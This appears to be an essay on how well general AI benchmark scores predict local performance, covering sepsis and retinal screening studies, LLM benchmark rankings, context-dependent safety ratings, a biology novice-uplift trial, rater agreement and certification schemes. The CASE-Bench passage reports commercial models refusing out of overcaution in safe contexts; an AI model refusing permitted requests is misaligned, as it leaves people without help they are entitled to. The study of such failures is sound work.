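Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after the new version went live. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and at three of the four systems it was within or above the 0.83 to 0.86 range that Epic had reported.

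| Health system | AUC | Risk score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and on every measure, but the right alert threshold differed between sites. Alerting at a score of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, while Michigan would need a threshold of 14 or lower to catch the same share. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or send its nurses too many alerts, even with the better model.

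The last column shows another effect of local practice. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the hospital has no blood count for the patient, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who had sepsis within that hour. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of those patients were so ill on arrival that a warning might not have helped, but the difference between the hospitals partly reflects how fast each draws and tests blood.

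This is good evidence for local checks, but not against general scores themselves. All four systems had first tuned the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how well the untuned version would have performed there. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Google's retinal screening

Google built a system that checks photographs of the eye for retinal damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness. In a 2016 test on stored American images, the system found 97.5% of the cases that needed a specialist when set to favour sensitivity. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand to learn what happened when they used the system.

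The system was designed to reject poor photographs instead of giving an unreliable result. MIT Technology Review, reporting on the work of Beede and colleagues, wrote that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

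None of this would lower the system's accuracy on the photographs it accepted, so a benchmark of clear images could have measured that accuracy correctly without measuring the extra journeys. The system also let nurses refer some patients immediately, instead of waiting days or weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) describes how the team kept the same software but changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

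Later studies confirmed that the system remained accurate when used to screen patients. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The system found 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and it raised about as many false alarms as they did. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom the system had screened. It correctly identified 97.0% of severe cases, and it still referred the four patients whose disease it had underrated.

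The problem of rejected images also appeared in India, where the system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the ophthalmologists who reviewed them considered only 13.1% unreadable. It rejected 32.5% of the images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. The accuracy figures leave out all of these images, so a reader needs the rejection rate as well as the accuracy figures to know what a clinic should expect.

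One product's success is also weak evidence that its competitors will work. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several retinal systems in India, which found between 59.7% and 97.7% of cases. The system with the best overall results found only 68.3%.

The camera may explain some failures. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a system trained on hospital photographs of dilated pupils. When field workers in India used it in people's homes, with handheld cameras and undilated pupils, it found only about 63% of the eyes that needed a referral. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports that another team's system, trained on handheld photographs from the start, found 93.9% of such cases. The two studies differ in other ways, but together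 they suggest that developers can close this kind of gap if they know about the camera in advance.

### How well benchmarks predict for language models

Evaluators can directly compare a sepsis model's results in two hospitals because the model is used for only one task. For language models, which are used for thousands of tasks, evaluators have mostly compared benchmarks with other benchmarks.

Those comparisons give general scores some support. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that the usual way of reporting results understates how closely benchmarks are related. Much of what the benchmarks measured reflected one general factor, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. The relationship between that factor and model size was also very stable, with a reliability of 0.97 out of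 1, compared with 0.53 for the raw scores. A buyer can reasonably expect a much stronger model to be better at most text-based tasks, including ones that nobody has benchmarked.

This helps less with the choice that most buyers face. Strong and weak models are easy to tell apart among 4,000 of all sizes, but a hospital usually compares three or four of the best, whose scores are so close that small differences in testing can change their order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own model rankings with those from HELM, a widely used set of language-model tests. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where models had to write out an answer that matched a label exactly. The likely reason for the weaker agreement was that HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not. Neither average is precise, because only three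 models appeared in both sets, and a single swap between neighbours then lowers a correlation from 1 to 0.5.

Rankings can also differ because the tests measure different things. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models' order on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, differed considerably from their order on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Neither test measures how well models perform at work, so a buyer can tell from the disagreement that at least one ranking would mislead them, but not which one.

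*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a test of how useful a leaderboard is to a buyer. Evaluators would rank systems on the benchmark and again under conditions outside it, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. In the least demanding version, the second ranking uses scenarios held back from the benchmark itself. Because these scenarios come from the same source as the rest, passing this version is only weak evidence that the rankings will hold elsewhere, but a leaderboard that fails it is very unlikely to predict results in a setting such as a hospital.

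Few researchers have tested whether benchmark scores predict outcomes in real work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which studies tests of common sense, describes the relationship between benchmark scores and usefulness as relatively unmapped. It also asks whether a specialised benchmark predicts anything that a model's general ability doesn't already predict. If it doesn't, a high score for common sense is just another sign of a strong model. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses cases from education, healthcare and software to argue that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for what people gain. Such cases show that the prediction can fail, but not how often it does, because researchers are less likely to write papers about systems that work as expected.

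Combining models makes it harder to predict whether general results will hold in a particular setting. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems made of several AI agents. Agents that rarely invented facts on their own did so at rates approaching 14% when they worked in a chain, because each had to work with the errors of the one before it.

### Judging the same answer with and without its context

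Safety scores can depend on context even when the model's output doesn't change. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 requests that look harmful with two contexts, one in which answering would be safe and one in which it would not. A question about how burglars open a lock, for instance, might come from a locksmith's apprentice or from someone outside a neighbour's house. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page.

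The context had a large effect on people's judgements, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The effect is partly by design, since the researchers wrote the contexts to be safe or unsafe. More usefully, the study found that seven models matched the majority human judgement between 78% and 89% of the time. Commercial models in particular often disagreed with people in safe contexts because they were overcautious, like some of the models in TrustLLM's tests.

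Users' circumstances matter in the same way. Advice on losing weight before a big event may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner and endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) asked three models common questions about health and money. They had OpenAI's o3 model rate each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for users whose profiles professionals had written. The scores below are for health advice first, then financial advice.

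| User described to the judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 5.1 / 5.0 | 5.1 / 4.9 | 5.0 / 4.6 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.4 / 5.8 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.1 / 5.4 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.5 / 4.9 | 4.2 / 4.7 | 4.0 / 4.4 |
| High vulnerability | 3.0 / 3.2 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 2.8 / 2.9 |

For the most vulnerable users, the rating fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", about two points for every model. The order of the models never changed, with GPT-5 first or tied for first in every comparison and Claude Sonnet 4 last. A company could therefore have used the context-free scores to choose among the three models, but not to decide whether to offer any of them to people in debt or recovering from an illness.

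The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. A judge given a long list of a person's troubles may give any advice a lower rating, however careful the advice is. The models' scores are also close enough that another judge might rank them differently.

A second experiment tested whether the problem would disappear if users described themselves. The researchers added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new answers. The scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the context-free rating. The details that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those users said they would mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. The study relied on what people said they would disclose, and real users may write less, or reveal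 more over a long conversation.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology provides the clearest contrast between benchmarks and use. Justen (2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*. On one of them, which asks how to troubleshoot virology experiments, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. People worried about biological weapons wanted to know whether such a model could make a beginner competent.

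Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

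The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helped. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. A combined analysis, which the researchers planned only after seeing how few people had finished, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI may have had no benefit, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

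Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Beginners may also use the models poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. Yet the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by copying someone than by reading.

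*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to more than 17%. Beginners can therefore get useful answers from these models. That makes the physical work a more likely obstacle in the laboratory trial than the conversation with the AI, although the two studies used different tasks and participants. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models and about beginners who now have more practice with them.

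### Three causes of a gap

These studies found gaps between general and local results for three reasons, each with a different remedy: the system was applied to different inputs or people, the people around it behaved differently, or the same result mattered more in the local setting.

| Cause | Example | Reweighting dimensions | Minimum requirements | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs or population | Handheld cameras; hospitals with more cancer patients | Doesn't help | Can limit use to tested conditions | Run the system on local cases |
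| Different behaviour around the system | Novices who can't spot a wrong answer | Doesn't help | Help once someone has measured the behaviour | Watch people use the system |
| Different stakes | Diet advice for someone recovering from anorexia | Can change which system ranks first | Can reject a system that is too risky | Needed if existing scores mix serious and minor failures |

#### Inputs and populations

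If a system finds 63% of cases when a clinic uses a handheld camera, its published accuracy is wrong for that clinic, however much weight the evaluation gives to accuracy. A minimum requirement will expose the problem only if the clinic measures performance with its own camera or the developer's conditions of use exclude handheld cameras.

Sometimes a buyer can correct for a different population without a new test by reweighting the results for each group of patients, much as Zhao did with kinds of request. For example, if 80% of a clinic's patients are over 60, the clinic can use the Indian results to estimate that the system will reject about 29% of its photographs (0.8 × 32.5% + 0.2 × 14.9%), compared with 20.9% in the published sample. The estimate assumes that the clinic's older patients resemble older patients in India and that its cameras and lighting are similar. The calculation is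 possible only because Brant and colleagues reported the two age groups separately.

#### Human behaviour

Changing the weights or setting minimum requirements cannot make up for tests that did not include people. A hospital could require nurses to respond to 90% of correct sepsis alerts, but it would have to observe nurses to know whether they do.

Behaviour can also be the easiest cause to fix. The Thai clinics reduced unnecessary journeys by changing who looked at a rejected image, and the novice trial suggests that better training or video demonstrations might help. Tests that include people can reveal such remedies, as the different results from ARIA's fixed prompts and field tests suggest. But they can't separate the software's contribution unless some participants work without it.

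#### Stakes

When only the stakes differ between settings, the existing measurements may be enough. Two hospitals with identical patients could use the same evaluation results for a sepsis model but choose different alert thresholds, because only one has spare nurses to check false alarms.

Setting a minimum score for each user group usually suits this problem better than using a weighted average. On Kempermann's ratings for health advice, GPT-5 scores 5.4 for users with low vulnerability and 3.0 for those with high vulnerability. If a fifth of a company's users were highly vulnerable and the rest had low vulnerability, the average would be 4.9, almost the same as the context-free score of 5.1. Requiring at least 4 for every group would rule out GPT-5 and the other two models. The company can reuse the models' existing answers here, but someone needs to rescore them with its users in mind.

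#### Telling the causes apart

The causes often occur together, but a hospital can separate them by adding one at a time. It could first run a sepsis model without alerts and compare the predictions with patients' outcomes. Any drop from the published accuracy must then come from the inputs, the patients or the definition of sepsis, because nobody has seen the predictions. The hospital could then turn on alerts in only some wards to see how staff respond.

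The order matters because alerts can change the data that evaluators use to judge them. The 2026 sepsis study defined a case partly by whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which could turn a false alarm into an apparent success. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small there. But it could be larger at a hospital that had never used such alerts, and the hospital would need results from before the launch to detect it.

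## Whether setting-specific results can be reproduced, compared and paid for

A hospital that evaluates a translation tool or a sepsis model in its own setting has to decide which errors are dangerous, how many it can tolerate and whose opinions to collect. Another competent team could decide differently and reach a different conclusion about the same system. Defenders of general scores can add that other hospitals couldn't easily compare the result with their own, and that few could afford such an evaluation.

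### Whether two assessors would agree

Researchers usually report agreement on a scale where 1 means assessors always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance. A negative number means they agree less often than they would by chance.

How much raters agree depends heavily on the task. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers coded what evaluation reports covered. For *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three types. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked psychiatrists to use a shared scoring guide to rate language models' replies to invented messages about mental health problems.

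| Task | Assessors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coding evaluation reports | 16 volunteers, working in varying pairs | 0.75 and 0.83 for two sets of reports |
| Sorting 87 legal requirements | Four raters | 0.69 |
| Rating 360 replies on eight qualities | Three psychiatrists | 0.09 to 0.30 |

The studies used different statistics, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the psychiatrists clearly agreed with each other much less than the people who sorted documents did. Even in the legal study, agreement was highest on duties to keep documentation and lowest where raters needed expert judgement to recognise an AI-specific risk.

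Jafari and colleagues give 0.40 as the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about replies on attention-deficit disorder. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. With a gap that wide, one psychiatrist might rate a chatbot 4.2 and another 2.5, so whether it met a minimum of 4 would depend on who rated it.

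Interviews showed that each psychiatrist had a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third focused on culture. More practice with the scoring guide probably wouldn't remove such differences, and an average of the three ratings might represent nobody's view.

The psychiatrists saw isolated replies without a patient's history, which may have made agreement harder. But clinicians who know the patient can also disagree. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of a standard diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians, health-equity experts and consumers rated medical answers for bias. Their agreement was modest or poor, and it varied with the group of raters, the scoring guide and the statistic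 used to measure it.

A low agreement score can also be misleading when nearly every answer is the same. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts checked facts that a software tool had drawn from the documentation of two AI systems. They answered yes to 62 of 72 questions (86%) about whether the facts were right, but their agreement score was −0.03. Two people who each said yes at random to 86% of questions would agree about 76% of the time, which leaves little agreement beyond chance for the score to measure.

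All five experts classed a hiring tool as high-risk under the EU AI Act. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell. The answer depended on a rule about biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their physical or behavioural features, and two experts thought the documentation alone didn't support applying it. The Act's duties depend on the risk class, so which class an expert chooses can determine whether a system is treated as needing a full assessment or as illegal.

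People with less expertise also struggle with these judgements. For *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large company used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the Act. They had the most trouble with legal definitions and the law's scope, and clear explanations and practical examples helped. In an Australian government trial across 21 agencies, 43% of survey responses named risk assessment as particularly challenging, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. Officials had to rate each risk after allowing for any safeguards, so they were judging both at once. The agency now plans to ask for a rating of the risk before safeguards, which should make the ratings more consistent.

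Assessors weren't asked to set weights in any of these studies, so the studies don't show whether two hospitals would give privacy the same weight. A difference in weights would matter only if it changed which system ranked first.

General tests can be hard to reproduce too. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran the same school mathematics benchmark on the same model. The Singaporean team scored 89.9%, the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). After sharing their code, the teams found that their programs extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test for which each team wrote its own instructions, scores ranged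 from 73.3 to 82.7.

The institutes could settle the mathematics result because they found the error that caused it and everyone accepted the correction. Psychiatrists who disagree about how firmly a chatbot should direct someone to seek help have no such error to find. A hospital can at least separate disagreements about the count of errors from disagreements about the acceptable number. Two teams should be able to agree on how many translated letters contain a wrong dose, even if they disagree about how many are acceptable. ARIA's annotators couldn't always separate counting from judgment, because whether an application had broken its rules was partly a matter of interpretation.

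### How a provider could obtain a good score

If honest assessors can reasonably make different choices, a provider can pick the ones that make its product look best. The simplest way is to choose the weights after seeing the results, as the DecodingTrust scores showed, but a provider can also choose the metric.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, describes two meanings of "faithfulness" among testers. It can mean that a source document supports everything in a summary, or only that the document doesn't contradict anything in it. If a summary of a patient's letter adds an allergy the letter never mentions, it fails under the first definition but passes under the second. A provider could choose the easier definition and truthfully report a high faithfulness score.

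The report also warns about summary scores that count every fact equally. A summary of a bowel examination report could be useless if it gets the number of polyps wrong, yet it would still score 95% if its other 19 facts were right.

A provider can also narrow the stated use by excluding difficult inputs, such as handwritten letters, or by specifying that a person will check the output. The maker of a translation tool might state that it only produces drafts for a qualified translator to check. This makes the tool's errors seem less serious, although many hospitals would buy it because they have no translator. The EU AI Act's rules on foreseeable misuse limit this tactic only if someone recognises the misuse as foreseeable.

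In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Andrea Ferrario describes a vendor that offers versions of the same facial-recognition system to two airports. Both versions are equally accurate, but one is faster, so it scores higher on the vendor's index of "system operational adequacy" and costs far more. The buyers object that passengers are queueing anyway, so the extra speed is worth nothing to them. The index may be calculated correctly, but the higher score reflects speed that these airports don't need.

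### Declared rules and changed systems

Ferrario proposes a standard format for declaring and justifying weights, which would cover these other choices too. Providers would list each dimension with its definition and metric, the test data, the pass levels, and the weights and rule used to combine the scores. They would also describe the intended users, the conditions of use and any excluded uses. An auditor could then see that the vendor's index rewarded speed, or that its faithfulness metric allowed invented details.

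A weight can be disclosed and still be a bad choice. The airport vendor could openly give speed 40% of the index and justify it by the needs of busy airports, so buyers would still need the separate scores.

The format would also help decide when a changed system needs a new assessment. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs one after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

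Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it on new data over about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Its accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but many of the doctors think it needs a full reassessment.

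Ferrario considers a system the same only if it keeps its function, its declared commitments and its overall level of trustworthiness. The emergency system keeps its function, but the new fairness constraints and explanations change its commitments. Unless the provider planned those changes in the original assessment, the changed system counts as a different one.

To judge the overall level, Ferrario suggests dividing the possible combinations of scores into bands. Small changes within a band wouldn't matter, but a system that moved into another band would be a candidate for reassessment. This makes the weights important. Suppose retraining lowers the emergency system's accuracy score from 92 to 84 and raises its fairness score from 70 to 82, and one band ends at 85.

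| Weights | Before retraining | After retraining | Crosses 85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 80%, fairness 20% | 87.6 | 83.6 | Yes |
| Accuracy 50%, fairness 50% | 81.0 | 83.0 | No |

A provider that could choose its weights after the update might avoid a new assessment by weighting the two equally. Ferrario's format prevents this by requiring evidence that later scores use the rule declared at the start.

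In the overall level, high scores on some dimensions can still offset a low score on another. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline on one dimension may be tolerable if the others remain high. Regulators could keep the bands but limit this offsetting by placing any system below a minimum accuracy in the lowest band. Under the Act, it also matters whether a change affects compliance, so a steady overall score wouldn't be enough if a system's accuracy no longer met the Act's requirements. The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario hasn't tested it on real assessments.

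### Whether certificates can rank deployed systems

A declaration comes from the provider, so some researchers want an outside body to do the evaluation. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, propose independent certification in tiers, with higher tiers requiring stronger evidence of benefit. Following the economist George Akerlof, they argue that buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a company gets no reward for spending money on safety. In a survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

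Under the proposal, certifiers would produce standardised results that let buyers rank systems against one another. They would also evaluate systems as deployed, including the users, the organisation and what happens over time. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict when the settings differ.

Suppose two hospitals use different translation tools. Tool A makes dangerous errors in 4% of letters, and staff at the first hospital catch half of those errors. Tool B makes dangerous errors in 3% of letters, but staff at the second hospital catch only a fifth. Dangerous errors therefore get past staff in 2% of letters at the first hospital and 2.4% at the second. The deployment of Tool A ranks higher, but a third hospital would do better to buy Tool B, because its own staff would check the letters whichever tool it bought.

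Certifiers could reduce this problem by testing both tools in the same hospitals, or in enough hospitals for differences between the staff to average out. That may be practical for common uses, such as translating medical letters or screening job applicants, but it would be much harder for a tool that only one rail operator uses.

They could also base the tiers on the strength of the evidence instead of the quality of the system. Papakonstantinou and colleagues use LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, as one model. A building can earn a certificate without a perfect score on every criterion, and its owner can see what would raise it to the next tier. However, a building stays in one place, so its certifier examines the product and its setting together, while a software company can sell the same tool to hundreds of hospitals, and evidence from one may not apply to the next. Buyers might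 also mistake the tiers for a ranking of quality. Even among systems that no buyer is choosing between, a song recommender with years of good evidence could reach a higher tier than a diagnostic tool with a short record.

According to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*, a May 2026 report by the testing company Resaro and the non-profit Partnership on AI argues that AI has no equivalent of the crash-test ratings available to car buyers, partly because benchmark results and performance in deployment diverge. Crash tests are easier to standardize than tests of AI in hospitals, because different cars can hit the same barrier at the same speed, while different hospitals can't easily supply the same nurses, patients and paperwork.

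Critics also object that organisations lack the measurements needed for certification. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading AI companies already have much of the evidence, such as test results, attack simulations, monitoring logs and incident records, and that certifiers could standardise and verify it. But test results and attack simulations mostly cover models before release, and the same paper argues that such evidence can't establish trustworthiness in use. Hospitals and banks hold much of the missing information about use.

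The tiers offer a partial solution. The base tier would rely on evidence that many companies already have, so its results could be fairly comparable but would reveal little about a particular workplace. The higher tiers would require evidence of real outcomes, which would be more useful locally but harder to compare. The proposal also calls for regular checks that certifiers agree, which looks like one of its most important conditions given the psychiatrists' results. Connecticut may provide some early evidence, since a law signed in June 2026 creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

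### What Singapore's pilot found about local testing

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a small-scale trial of local testing. It matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and an assistant for investigating money laundering. The testers had to examine each application as a whole, not just its model.

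Testers used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mainly for risks that recur across uses, such as toxic content and insecure code. Benchmarks couldn't show whether an answer drawn from a company's own documents was accurate and complete, so testers more often wrote cases for each use or simulated unusual situations. At Changi General Hospital, for example, the testing firm checked the tool's final recommendations for follow-up care, whether the tool had extracted the right facts from the reports, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guidelines. Checking each step helped show where an error had occurred.

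The tests were affordable for a large organisation. Many took the two teams a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $7,500 to $15,000. Wang and colleagues estimated a similar cost, $9,000, for generating GPT-4's answers to DecodingTrust, but each local test covered only one application.

Thirteen of the 17 participants found it hard to get suitable test data, and five had trouble with confidentiality, privacy or security. Testers also needed a lot of time from the organisations' own experts, such as doctors, to decide what counted as a good answer. In the foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complains about the cost and complexity for organisations without AI expertise or large security budgets.

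Most of the tests also used only a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common failures but not rare ones. With 300 independent cases, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that occurs 0.1% of the time. A guest article in the pilot report says that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. But 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of catching it, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

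The pilot provides little evidence on whether local results can be reproduced. Testers of three applications reported trouble repeating results because the same input produced different answers. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but one tried to make it misbehave while the other simulated ordinary passengers, so their results can't be used to check whether two testers would agree. Participants asked for standards that would let two testers get the same result from the same system.

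The organisers chose not to see the test results, so the pilot also can't show how well the applications performed or whether the tests predicted later failures. In the follow-up programme, which the foundation describes in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results still stay confidential to the tester and the organisation unless they agree to share them. Confidentiality probably encourages companies to take part, but it prevents other buyers from learning from the tests. The foundation was also working towards paying part of the testers' fees, which would help smaller organisations.

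### General tests by developers and local tests by deployers

One compromise is for developers and deployers to divide the testing. The developer of a general-purpose model can't test every use, since the same model may be asked to summarise contracts, plan meals or act as a therapist. The developer can, however, test for faults that matter in many uses, such as leaking personal data, and publish the results. Each deployer then tests its own application on its own tasks. The Singapore testers divided their methods similarly, using benchmarks for common risks and new test cases for local ones.

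Governments have moved in this direction too. NIST's Mark Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that the agency values both generalisable and context-specific evaluation. Its ARIA programme does not certify systems. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government?* (2025) describes a UK government testing framework that lets teams combine test modules according to a system's type, use and risk, so a team with a low-risk tool can skip tests that a hospital would need.

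This division assumes that deployers can do their part. The AI Verify Foundation says in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* that firms with the necessary technical expertise are still scarce. Australian participants said that officials filling in the assessment were sometimes unaware of the gaps in their knowledge of AI risks. The law may not help deployers much. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act leaves part of the assessment of concrete risks to the provider or deployer, under criteria that are often abstract.

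Even if both sides do their work well, they can both miss some failures. A third company often turns the model into a product by adding instructions, a document search and filters. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, an account of its work in the pilot, reports that the same model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on how the prompts were structured and on the subject matter. The model's developer doesn't see what the third company added, and a hospital may assume that the developer's results already cover it.

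Updates create another gap, because a change to the model a month after the hospital's test may improve its general scores while making the tool worse at translating doses. Neither the developer nor the hospital would notice unless the hospital repeated its test. Singapore's plan to accredit testing firms, which the foundation expected to open in the third quarter of 2026, doesn't close these gaps. The plan includes a warning to buyers that an assessment may not cover differences between deployments, connections to other companies' systems or later changes.

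Hospitals that use the same tool for the same work could fill some of the gaps by sharing tests. If twelve hospitals each spent 80 hours on a separate evaluation, they would need 960 hours. If they spent 60 hours together designing a common test and 20 hours each on local checks, they would need 300. They could also compare results on the common part and warn each other about failures.

Hospitals would need to know that they were using the same system before reusing one another's evidence. The provider in Ferrario's emergency example has licensed its system to twelve institutions, and engineers at one hospital have modified it. Providers may also sell one system under several names. Ferrario's standard format would help, because hospitals could compare the declared purpose, commitments, version and current scores. Each hospital would still have to check what its own staff do with the output,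 and repeat that check when the system or the work changes.
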